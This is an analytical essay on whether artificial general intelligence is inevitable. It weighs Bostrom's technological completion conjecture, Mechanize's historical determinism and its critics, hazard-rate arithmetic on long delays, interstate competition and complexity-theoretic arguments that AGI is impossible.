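# Is the Eventual Development of Artificial General Intelligence Inevitable?

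## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at or above the level of skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Many of the people who build AI, and many who fear it, think AGI will come sooner or later whatever anyone decides. Others think governments and companies could put it off for as long as they chose. The disagreement is partly about what machines can do, but mostly about whether enough people could decline, for long enough, to build something so useful to whoever had it.

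Definitions of AGI vary widely. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% on tests like those psychologists give to people. *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) defines AGI much more strictly, as a system that matches the smartest humans in essentially every domain, pursues goals for over a month, runs at least five times faster than a person, is easy to copy and costs less than human labour. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

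The choice of definition matters because, under a loose enough one, AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. If they are right, nobody can prevent AGI any more, and the remaining question is whether superintelligence is inevitable. But specialists still dispute that AGI has arrived if the term means a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, and under that definition it is still an open question whether AGI can be prevented.

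### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Engineers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. They run it on an enormous body of text, code and images, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the data slightly better. Further training rewards the model for following instructions and for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Training takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. People in the field call the computation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time.

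A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Limits on any of these could slow development, but some are easier to limit than others. Advanced chips are physical objects that few firms can make, so a government can count and withhold them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and very hard to recall once they are out. Skilled people can change employer or country, and they can also refuse the work. AI Now stressed in 2025 that a handful of companies already controlled access to data and compute at the scale the leading models required. That concentration gives those companies power, but it also means a regulator has fewer companies to oversee.

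### Four claims under one word

People who call AGI inevitable may mean any of four things:

1. AGI is physically possible.
2. AGI will come if research continues.
3. AGI will come whatever governments and companies decide.
4. Resisting AGI is pointless.

Few people in the debate deny that AGI is possible, though some do. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay from October 2026, argues that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems a builder of AGI would have to model. But AGI could be possible without being inevitable, because there are many possible things that nobody will ever bother to make.

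The claim that AGI will come if research continues is stronger, but still conditional. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version, the technological completion conjecture, which says that people will obtain every important basic capability that is possible unless development efforts effectively cease. Someone can fully accept this conjecture without having a view on whether those efforts will cease.

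The claim that AGI will be developed whatever governments and companies decide is unconditional, so it is about politics as much as engineering. No result about neural networks could establish it alone, because it is also a claim about what legislatures, armies and boards of directors will do over decades, including ones that do not exist yet.

Even if AGI were certain to arrive one day, resistance could still change when it arrives, who builds it and what precautions they take. Resistance would be pointless only if none of those mattered. Few people consider medicine a waste of time because every patient eventually dies. Even if AGI is not inevitable, however, resistance by a single firm can be futile, since a firm that stops alone may achieve very little even if all the firms stopping together would achieve a great deal.

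The physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts the first two claims and rejects the others. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that people could build AGI and superintelligence and are on course to do so. Aguirre nonetheless argues for hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at about the human level, while allowing a large industry in useful tools below those limits. The essay calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate". Believing that AGI will arrive if development continues on its current course is consistent with believing that people can stop it.

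Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, draw a similar line between "strong" believers in an AI transformation, who hold that it must happen, and "weak" ones, who hold only that it probably will. They put the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge in the strong camp for a 1983 statement that runaway technological change was certain, even though nobody could yet describe how it would come about. Bostrom belongs in the weak camp because he made the outcome depend on two conditions, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible, and granted that neither was guaranteed. In ordinary conversation, people switch between the two positions without noticing. They often cite evidence that AGI is very likely as support for the much bolder claim that it is inevitable.

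### Eventually, soon and indefinitely

Fisher and Severini think that anyone who expects AGI on the horizon has to assume, among other things, that technology will keep improving exponentially. That seems right if the claim is that AGI will come soon, but the claim that it will come eventually does not require exponential improvement. Even after a long stagnation, slow progress would lead to AGI if nothing stopped it. An economist who expects AI to disappoint for thirty years has therefore given no reason to think that AGI will never come. Equally, even a correct forecast that AGI will arrive within two years shows only what happens on the present course, not that no other course was open.

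The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance that someone builds AGI in a given year if nobody has built it before. If *h* stays the same every year, the chance that AGI still does not exist after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With an illustrative hazard rate of 2%, that chance is about 82% after ten years, 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred. Any constant hazard rate above zero, however small, makes AGI practically certain given enough time.

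But the rate need not be constant. If it is 2% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the chance that AGI never comes levels off at about 67%. So "it only has to happen once", perhaps the most common argument for inevitability, depends on an assumption about how the hazard rate changes over time. Better monitoring and settled habits of restraint would lower the rate, while cheaper hardware and spreading knowledge would raise it.

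This is also why a delay of years and an indefinite delay are different proposals. A ten-year pause is compatible with AGI being inevitable, and its value depends on what people do with the ten years. An indefinite delay has no fixed end date, so people have to keep renewing it and it has to keep working while they do, but it doesn't require a decision that binds everyone for ever. Sharpe, for instance, proposes holding off until there is good reason to be confident that AGI is safe, which someone who thinks AGI will be good in 2150 could support.

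### Who affirms it and who denies it

The best-known version comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told Cade Metz of the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible." Altman was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime atomic bomb project. Metz published the remark in a 2023 profile, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted. Taken literally, the remark is a leap from the first claim to the third. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, quoted it at the start of a July 2025 Guardian essay and answered that "No technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI". Lovely argued that technology comes from human choices under powerful pressures, and that people have redirected such pressures before.

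Lovely also described the more extreme position of the effective accelerationists, a Silicon Valley movement. They derive AGI's inevitability from the second law of thermodynamics and describe markets and technology as an engine that nobody can stop. It is hard to see how the derivation could work, because the second law holds in every possible human future, including those in which people ban large training runs.

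AI Now was less interested in whether the prediction is true than in how it benefits the people who make it. It argued that talk of AGI gives a "veneer of inevitability" to decisions made by companies and officials. In its view, companies need not justify continuing to develop AGI if they can say that a competitor would build it anyway. Governments gain an excuse for not addressing the harms AI causes today, and investors keep funding data centres because AGI always seems close. AI Now added that people who warn of extinction contribute to this, since they too describe AI as all-powerful and so encourage the idea of a race that the United States must win.

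AI Now's critique relied partly on doubts about whether scaling up existing methods could lead to AGI at all, and the models of 2026 have made those doubts much harder to hold. Its argument about companies' interests does not depend on those doubts, but it does not show that AGI is avoidable either. Companies that gain from calling AGI inevitable may still be right.

Some of the people closest to the technology no longer talk as if resistance were pointless. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. That is compatible with thinking AGI itself unavoidable, but it fits poorly with the 2019 maxim that each further step would happen because it could. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has called on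 AI firms to slow down. In September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists from both companies, urged governments to act before AI research becomes automated, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Their appeal suggests they believe governments can affect the outcome.

### How the belief can help to make itself true

The word "inevitable" matters in practice because beliefs about AGI, unlike beliefs about the weather, may affect whether AGI is developed.

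If a company's directors think a rival will build AGI anyway, they will carry on, because stopping would give up the company's position and prevent nothing. The rival's directors see this and reason the same way. Similarly, a government that expects every treaty to fail will not put much effort into negotiating or verifying one, so the treaty fails for lack of effort. Vinge had noticed the competitive part of this reasoning by 1993. Fisher and Severini conclude from it that if AGI does become inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

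Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, describes a second route, through money and attention. Barkett compared an essay by Altman with one by Amodei, both from autumn 2024, and found that each presents AGI as the next stage of history. Such expectations attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make AGI more likely. Meanwhile, people stop considering alternatives, such as a slower pace or different institutions in charge, without anyone having argued against them. The evidence is a close reading of the two essays, which Barkett acknowledges cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

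The effect seems real, but nobody in this literature has measured its size, and there are reasons not to overstate it. The US government of the 1980s believed in a great leap in machine intelligence and put a billion dollars into a Strategic Computing Initiative, but the technology was not ready, and AI Now itself cites the program as a failure. Matthew Barnett, replying to Sharpe online, argued that the builders of AI already have reason to weigh the danger, because a catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. If they press on, he argued, they do so mainly because they judge the gamble worth taking, not because they feel trapped by their rivals. To the extent that he is right, persuading them that AGI is avoidable would change less than critics of inevitability hope.

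In the same discussion, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued that calling a moratorium unrealistic makes it more so. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that optimism has drawbacks too. He accepted that the US and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies, and he favoured an agreement between them. But he argued that if the United States paused alone in the hope that others would follow, and they did not, the race would be closer and there would be less time for safety work when it mattered most. Shulman's worry seems a good reason to care which kind of restraint people ask for, but it doesn't support the idea that all restraint is hopeless.

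### The premises an inevitability argument needs

To show that AGI is not just possible but will be developed whatever anyone decides, an argument has to establish roughly the following claims. Strong support for one can make up for weak support for another. If the hardware became cheap enough, for example, it would matter much less how many governments were willing to hold back. Still, if any of the claims remains doubtful, the argument shows only that AGI is likely.

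1. People eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, unless they stop trying.
2. AGI is among the things that people can build.
3. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability keeps falling, until many could afford AGI.
4. The rewards are so large, and the capable actors so numerous, that someone will always want to try.
5. Control of the chip supply cannot hold those actors back indefinitely.
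6. Companies and national governments will not restrain themselves for long.
7. States cannot reach an international agreement, verify it and keep it in force.
8. Even under a ban on frontier training runs, capability would creep up to AGI by other routes.
9. The cases in which people did hold back a technology are too unlike AGI to offer much hope.
10. The know-how for building advanced AI would survive a long halt, so that someone could always take up the work again.

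## The argument that every possible technology gets built

The technological completion conjecture is the most careful version of the idea that people will build whatever they can. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) limits the conjecture to "important basic capabilities" and to cases where development efforts "do not effectively cease".

A capability is something people can do, and several technologies may provide it. The conjecture can therefore be true even if many particular machines never get built. If aeroplanes can carry passengers across an ocean, for example, nobody has to perfect the airship. The words "important" and "basic" exclude trivial abilities. People can argue about which abilities are trivial, but AI that does nearly all cognitive work would not be trivial by any reasonable standard. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's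 wiki, drops both words and applies the conjecture to every capability that physics allows. That version is harder to believe, since many of those capabilities would be useless.

Bostrom also distinguishes having a capability from using it. For AGI the difference is small, because it is hard to know that a design works without training and running the system.

Bostrom gives two main reasons for the conjecture. First, if a difficult project can be divided into feasible steps, its difficulty affects how long it takes but not whether it happens. Second, a capability that nobody prioritizes can still arrive, either by an indirect route or because instruments and understanding have improved enough that it takes little effort. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines where piles form first, but the whole box eventually fills if they keep pouring.

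### Neglecting a technology and forbidding it

If people gave up science and technology altogether, through collapse or by choice, the conjecture would not apply. If they stopped only AI research, the conjecture, read literally, would still predict AGI, because by "development efforts" Bostrom means science and technology in general, and those would continue. But the reasons for believing the conjecture do not support that prediction. They explain why a neglected technology eventually gets built, once a tiny effort is enough. An effective ban would prevent even that effort for as long as the ban lasted.

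Bostrom writes that the conjecture would be false if people never developed some technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent, successful ban on AGI would be such a case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to prove that a ban must fail is assuming what they set out to prove.

The conjecture is more useful as a warning about enforcement, because the project that inspectors have to find gets smaller as the surrounding science advances. Bostrom describes other obstacles to humanity giving up technological development beyond some level. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, and their decision would have to bind every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years. A ban on AGI alone would require people to give up much less, since they could go on improving medicine, transport and most software, but it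 would still have to be worldwide and lasting.

### The claim that the course is already fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They come close to predicting AGI, because they expect AI agents to replace human workers entirely. They think such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist workers.

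Bostrom claims much less. His position is consistent with a history in which the Industrial Revolution came at a different time, or never came and inventions accumulated slowly instead. Barnett and colleagues drop the conjecture's "if" condition and claim to know the rough order of events as well as the outcome.

Part of their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough compute to train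 a model at GPT-4's level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues' other evidence comes from civilisations that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem that a society faces often has only one efficient solution, so societies end up with it regardless of their culture.

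### What simultaneous invention can show

Sociologists made the point about simultaneous invention long ago. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traces the idea's influence to a 1917 article by the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber and a 1922 list, by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, of some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton also noticed that scholars had kept rediscovering the idea over centuries. In 1961 he had proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, and that only those made once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an online essay about Merton's work, describes how this reduced the importance of genius. In this account, a great scientist does the work of many lesser ones and so speeds up discovery, but the others would have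 made the same discoveries later. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other people made them again.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support, but his claim was conditional. He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Mechanize's essay focuses on the accumulated knowledge, but a ban on frontier training runs would reduce the attention investigators give the problem by making it illegal, unfunded or disreputable to pursue.

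The sample is also skewed, because a list of simultaneous inventions contains only things that somebody invented. Suppose a thousand inventions are within a society's reach, and several people work on each of 500 of them while nobody works on the rest. A historian would later find 500 inventions, nearly all with rival claimants, and might conclude that an invention is inevitable once it becomes possible, because the other 500 would leave no trace in the record. We can use the list to estimate how likely an invention was to have a second inventor, given that it had a first. To conclude that every possible invention gets made, we would also need to know how many possible inventions nobody made.

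But inventions made only once aren't good evidence for the other side. Once something is widely known, nobody has a reason to invent it again, so a single inventor may just have beaten others to it.

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are rarely indispensable. If Bell had given up, the world would probably have got the telephone from Gray. This is a reason to doubt that one company could prevent AGI by abstaining. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone had to abstain, because Bell and Gray drew on the same science, filed at the same patent office and hoped for the same market. Merton wrote that scientists who work far apart are responding to "much the same social and intellectual forces", and a change in those forces would affect all the rivals at once.

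### What separate civilisations can show

Comparing the Aztecs with the Spanish avoids part of this problem, since the two peoples shared no laws or markets. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* that the comparison leaves out their differences. He named the essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved and who is damned before they are born.

Drago's best example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that civilisations all developed separately. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but didn't use carts, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows or handcarts, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto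 the animals' backs. He also points to a Greek mechanical computer of the second century BC, which nobody matched for well over a thousand years, and to large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas where people never invented the bureaucratic state.

These cases are good evidence against a fixed order, but weaker evidence against the claim that technologies arrive eventually, since wheeled vehicles are common in Mexico today. Drago replies that spreading is different from inventing. Carts came to Mexico from people who already had them, and if the whole world held back from AGI, there would be no outsiders to bring it. But the societies in Drago's examples got the technologies they lacked because none of them managed to stay isolated, and a ban on AGI that left out one capable country would have the same weakness.

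### Whether incentives decide the outcome

Barnett and colleagues accept that some technologies can be restrained. They say governments found it easy to hold back nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams could supply electricity instead. They think the real test is a technology with no substitute. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than anything else in an arsenal, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They think human cloning, an apparent exception, proves little because it would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge and has been feasible for only about one generation.

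Drago objects that this is a retreat. The essay first claims that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but by the end it claims this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because a determinist can always say afterwards that a technology people went without must not have been decisive.

The charge is fair for some of the essay's cases, but the claim can be repaired. Someone could decide in advance how large and quick an advantage has to be, and how poor the substitutes, and then count how often people went without technologies that met the standard. AGI would certainly meet it, but very few other technologies would, so the rule depends heavily on nuclear weapons and a handful of similar cases. That is too few to justify certainty that restraint will fail, though they might justify pessimism.

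Drago argues that people can change which technologies come first. Renewable energy became competitive with fossil fuels only after governments and investors subsidized it. He thinks AI arrived early for similar reasons. Google published the research behind modern language models when other choices would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. Drago wants talented people to build AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. He argues that their refusal to build AI that replaces workers can matter, because so few people can advance the field that Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. He adds that Mechanize's essay ends by advertising jobs, which he takes as a sign that the outcome is not settled.

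The jibe about recruitment does not quite work, since a company can think an outcome certain and still want it sooner. The examples of steering are better, but they mostly show that people can bring a technology forward, and so perhaps that they could have delayed it. Drago does not show that people could leave AGI unbuilt for good. A substitute would reduce demand for AGI only if it were nearly as useful, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that it could be. Researchers will also lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work.

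### Competition between societies

Incentives alone do not explain why societies with different values would all follow them. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism. In his account, societies that choose to adopt more powerful technology become richer and better armed, and their neighbours then copy them, come under their control or lose influence. Eventually powerful technology spreads everywhere, whether or not most people wanted it. Dafoe used the idea to reconcile the findings of scholars who study a single invention, who tend to find that people's choices shaped it, with those of scholars who study many societies over centuries, who tend to find that competition has removed most of the choices that made a society weaker.

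Milner and Solstad tested a closely related idea in *Technological Change and the International System*. They followed the use of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated among states, which Milner and Solstad take to be periods of stronger competition. They argue that established interests lobby against new technology that threatens them, and cite an estimate that such lobbying accounts for half of the differences in how fast technologies spread. A leader who fears other countries has a reason to override the lobby. Stalin, for example, said in 1931 that his country had to catch up with the industrial powers or "go under".

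This supports Dafoe's mechanism but also limits what we can conclude from it. If the pressure to adopt technology rises and falls with rivalry between states, it depends on politics, which can change. Milner and Solstad also studied adoption, not invention. Selection can explain how a technology spreads once some society has it and is pulling ahead, but no country can pull ahead with AGI before it exists. The first country to build it would be acting on an expectation that AGI would bring power, and on a fear that others expected the same. Competition rewards technologies that strengthen their owners, and it is an open question whether AGI would. Governments might revise their expectation if they came to think that whoever built AGI would lose control of it.

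Critics on the forum LessWrong objected more generally that Mechanize treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. Jan Kulveit argued that humanity is not very coordinated today but is becoming more so, and that a civilisation capable of acting on its intentions could choose which of the possible technologies to develop. Another contributor argued that history often depends on what a few people do at a few moments. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and declined to report it as an attack, though a different officer might have followed the procedure and reported it.

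Petrov's decision shows that one person can decide a large outcome, but such luck is unlikely to postpone AGI indefinitely. One person's refusal might prevent it this year, but someone would have to refuse again next year. Kulveit's objection matters more because growing coordination could make each year safer than the one before. It is hard to say whether coordination will grow, because Kulveit asserts the trend without measuring it, and states have so far coordinated much better on some dangers than on others.

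### The arithmetic of long horizons

The hazard rate *h*(*t*), the yearly chance that someone builds AGI, can change with time. Its integral over the whole period is *H*. The chance of getting through each short interval without AGI is slightly less than 1, and multiplying these chances together gives exp(−*H*), the chance that no one builds AGI during the period. The chance that someone does is therefore 1 − exp(−*H*).

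With a constant hazard of 1% a year, *H* is 1 after a hundred years and the chance of AGI is 63%. After five hundred years, *H* is 5 and the chance is 99.3%. If the hazard starts at 1% a year but halves every twenty years, *H* never exceeds about 0.29, and the chance that AGI is ever built is about 25%. The table compares these with some other paths. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

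| Hazard, starting at 1% a year | Chance of AGI in 100 years | In 500 years | Over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 20 years | over 99.9% | practically 100% | 100% |
| Stays constant | 63% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Falls towards 0.1% and stays there | 30% | 53% | 100% |
| Halves in 20 years, then in 40 more, then in 80 more, and so on | 30% | 48% | 100% |
| Halves every 20 years | 24% | 25% | 25% |

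For the path that levels off, the excess above 0.1% halves every twenty years.

The fourth row shows that a falling hazard isn't always enough, because it can approach zero so slowly that the total still grows without limit. Bostrom makes the same point about a civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering. He writes that the cycle will eventually end unless the chance of breaking out of it shrinks towards zero fast enough.

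The starting hazard matters as much as its rate of decline. When the hazard halves at regular intervals, *H* over all time is the starting hazard multiplied by the halving time and divided by 0.69. If the present hazard is 20% a year, which is not an extreme view in 2026, it would have to halve every year to give the same 25%. At that level gradual improvement would come too late, so a policy of postponement would have to begin with a large, sudden drop in the hazard before it could rely on slow progress.

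The long-run arithmetic is less bleak if a delay does not have to last for ever. If the chance of AGI being built is a constant 0.01% a year, the chance over a thousand years is less than 10%, and many people would happily accept that risk.

The other qualification is that nobody knows the hazard, and this uncertainty affects the probability of eventual AGI. Suppose someone thinks a particular ban is equally likely to hold for ever or to leave a constant yearly hazard of 1%. Their probability of AGI over all time is 50%, not 100%. If a century then passed without AGI, they should become about 73% confident that the ban would hold for ever, and their estimate of the yearly hazard should fall from 0.5% to about 0.27%, because a long period without AGI is evidence that the ban can last. The argument that any steady risk must eventually come true therefore works only if we are sure that there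 is a steady risk.

The hazard could fall for reasons other than better monitoring and settled habits of restraint. Governments could come to fear one another less, which Milner and Solstad's results suggest would weaken the pressure to adopt powerful technology. Limited but useful AI could satisfy much of the demand for AGI, as Drago hopes. People might even lose some of the know-how needed to build it. Falling costs would raise the hazard, as would progress in neighbouring sciences, which would reduce the effort required. A new rivalry between great powers or the collapse of a treaty could reverse decades of decline in the hazard within a few years.

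Some ways of lowering the hazard would have serious drawbacks. Bostrom pointed out that worldwide surveillance, or technology for controlling what people want, might stop unwelcome research, but that either could change human life about as profoundly as the technologies it was meant to prevent. He also thought that a very stable political system with much greater surveillance powers was one of the more plausible ways for technology to stay at the same level for a long time.

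## Whether AGI can be built at all

The hazard-rate calculation depends on AGI being possible. If AGI is impossible, the hazard is zero every year even without a ban, and the second premise of the argument for inevitability is false.

### The argument from the brain

The main reason to think that a machine can have general intelligence is that the brain already has it. The brain is a physical object that weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, yet it does all the cognitive work that people do. The laws of physics therefore allow whatever general intelligence requires.

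That doesn't show that people could build AGI. The argument needs a further assumption, which its defenders usually take from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. (The physicist David Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one cannot meet his strict standard.) If the principle is true, a computer could simulate a brain. Many people accept the principle, but it is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Even if it is true, engineers would have to find a suitable program with the time, data and energy available.

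The linguist Emily Bender doubts that brains are much like computers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) points out that people have long compared the brain to the technology of their day. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer to a piano, and later writers to telephone wiring. This is a good reason not to treat the comparison as a fact, but the argument that AGI can be built does not depend on it. Computers predict the orbits of planets very well, even though planets are not computers. A simulation often cannot replace the real thing, since a simulated storm produces no rain. Cognitive work is different, because a simulated mathematician's proof would be as good as anyone else's.

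The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could equal a mind, an older objection that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) sets out and disputes. The logician Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas thought that a person could see that such a statement was true, while a machine built on the system could not. But a person can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody could check that for a system as complicated as a large AI model. Skilled people also do their jobs without settling such statements, and an AGI could too.

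### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that thinking is a form of computation. Their objection is that nobody could find the right program by training on data in a realistic amount of time. They offer a mathematical proof, the Ingenia Theorem, which they named after an imaginary engineer called Dr Ingenia.

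Ingenia wants a program that behaves like a person. Strings of binary digits represent situations and behaviours, and the length *n* of a situation measures how complicated it can be. In each situation *s*, people might show any behaviour in a set *B*ₛ, which is part of a larger set *B* of all possible behaviours. Ingenia can draw examples of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*, which represents what people do. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

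Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If people might do any of 5 things out of 1,000, guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The required margin, ε(*n*), can shrink as situations become more complicated, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time.

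Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways too. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any learning method, including those of the future, and a program that meets the standard definitely exists. They still prove that the problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Ingenia might succeed with very simple situations, but the time needed would become astronomical as the situations approached the complexity of real life. Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on a standard assumption that certain well-studied problems have no fast solution.

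The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples, each consisting of a string and a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. The solver could repeat this many times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best. If the best program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist; otherwise, there would almost certainly be none. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

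Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations. They say the same of AI that aims only at a broad human capacity such as language or reasoning. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, in their view, because putting the pieces together would be intractable. They also think their theorem refutes the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody can promise that a search will succeed unless they have a feasible way to carry it out.

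### What the proof leaves out

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the theorem and that conclusion. He explains that van Rooij and colleagues use *D* to mean human behaviour when they describe the problem, but any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently when they prove the theorem. The examples in Hirahara's puzzle need not resemble anything people do, so a method could learn human behaviour very well and still be useless for the puzzle. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

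The problem is that every step of the proof still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks had learned to do by 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Learning is feasible in such cases because the data have structure and the learning method suits that structure. Photographs contain edges, textures and objects, and chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. Every learning method has inductive biases, built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design particularly suited to natural images. A proof that human behaviour cannot feasibly be learned would have to define that behaviour precisely and show that no feasible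 method has suitable biases.

One way to repair the proof is to find parts of human behaviour that nobody could learn from examples. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so well that examples of the output reveal almost nothing. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper, and the written intermediate steps may make the algorithm much easier to learn. Many of these algorithms probably already exist as computer code.

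People have read too much into this kind of result before. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that training even a network with two hidden units and one output unit is NP-complete, and so is thought to have no fast general solution. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this describes the worst case and does not make every practical case hard. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters.

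Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI, though it does not show that AGI is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. AGI also has to do only the work that people do, without necessarily behaving like a person, just as a program can play excellent chess without making the moves a person would make.

### The mind as a complex system

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different reason for thinking AGI is impossible. As strict materialists, they believe the mind is entirely physical. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics can model only partially, and that a computer can only carry out mathematical models.

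Their argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player, who has about as many bad rounds as good ones, loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting sum, while the typical player has about 0.5% of that sum left.

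Machine learning assumes that a model will face the same kinds of data in use as it did in training. The textbook Deep Learning with Python gives the example of a model trained on ImageNet that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard, because its training data included no sofas. Landgrebe and Smith think human life always produces such surprises. In their view, no sample of past behaviour can represent it, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in the future.

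Critics raise three objections to the argument from the brain. First, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is unproved. Second, applying it to a brain would require knowing the equations that govern roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the particles' initial state, which nobody could measure. Third, even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict the open world around it.

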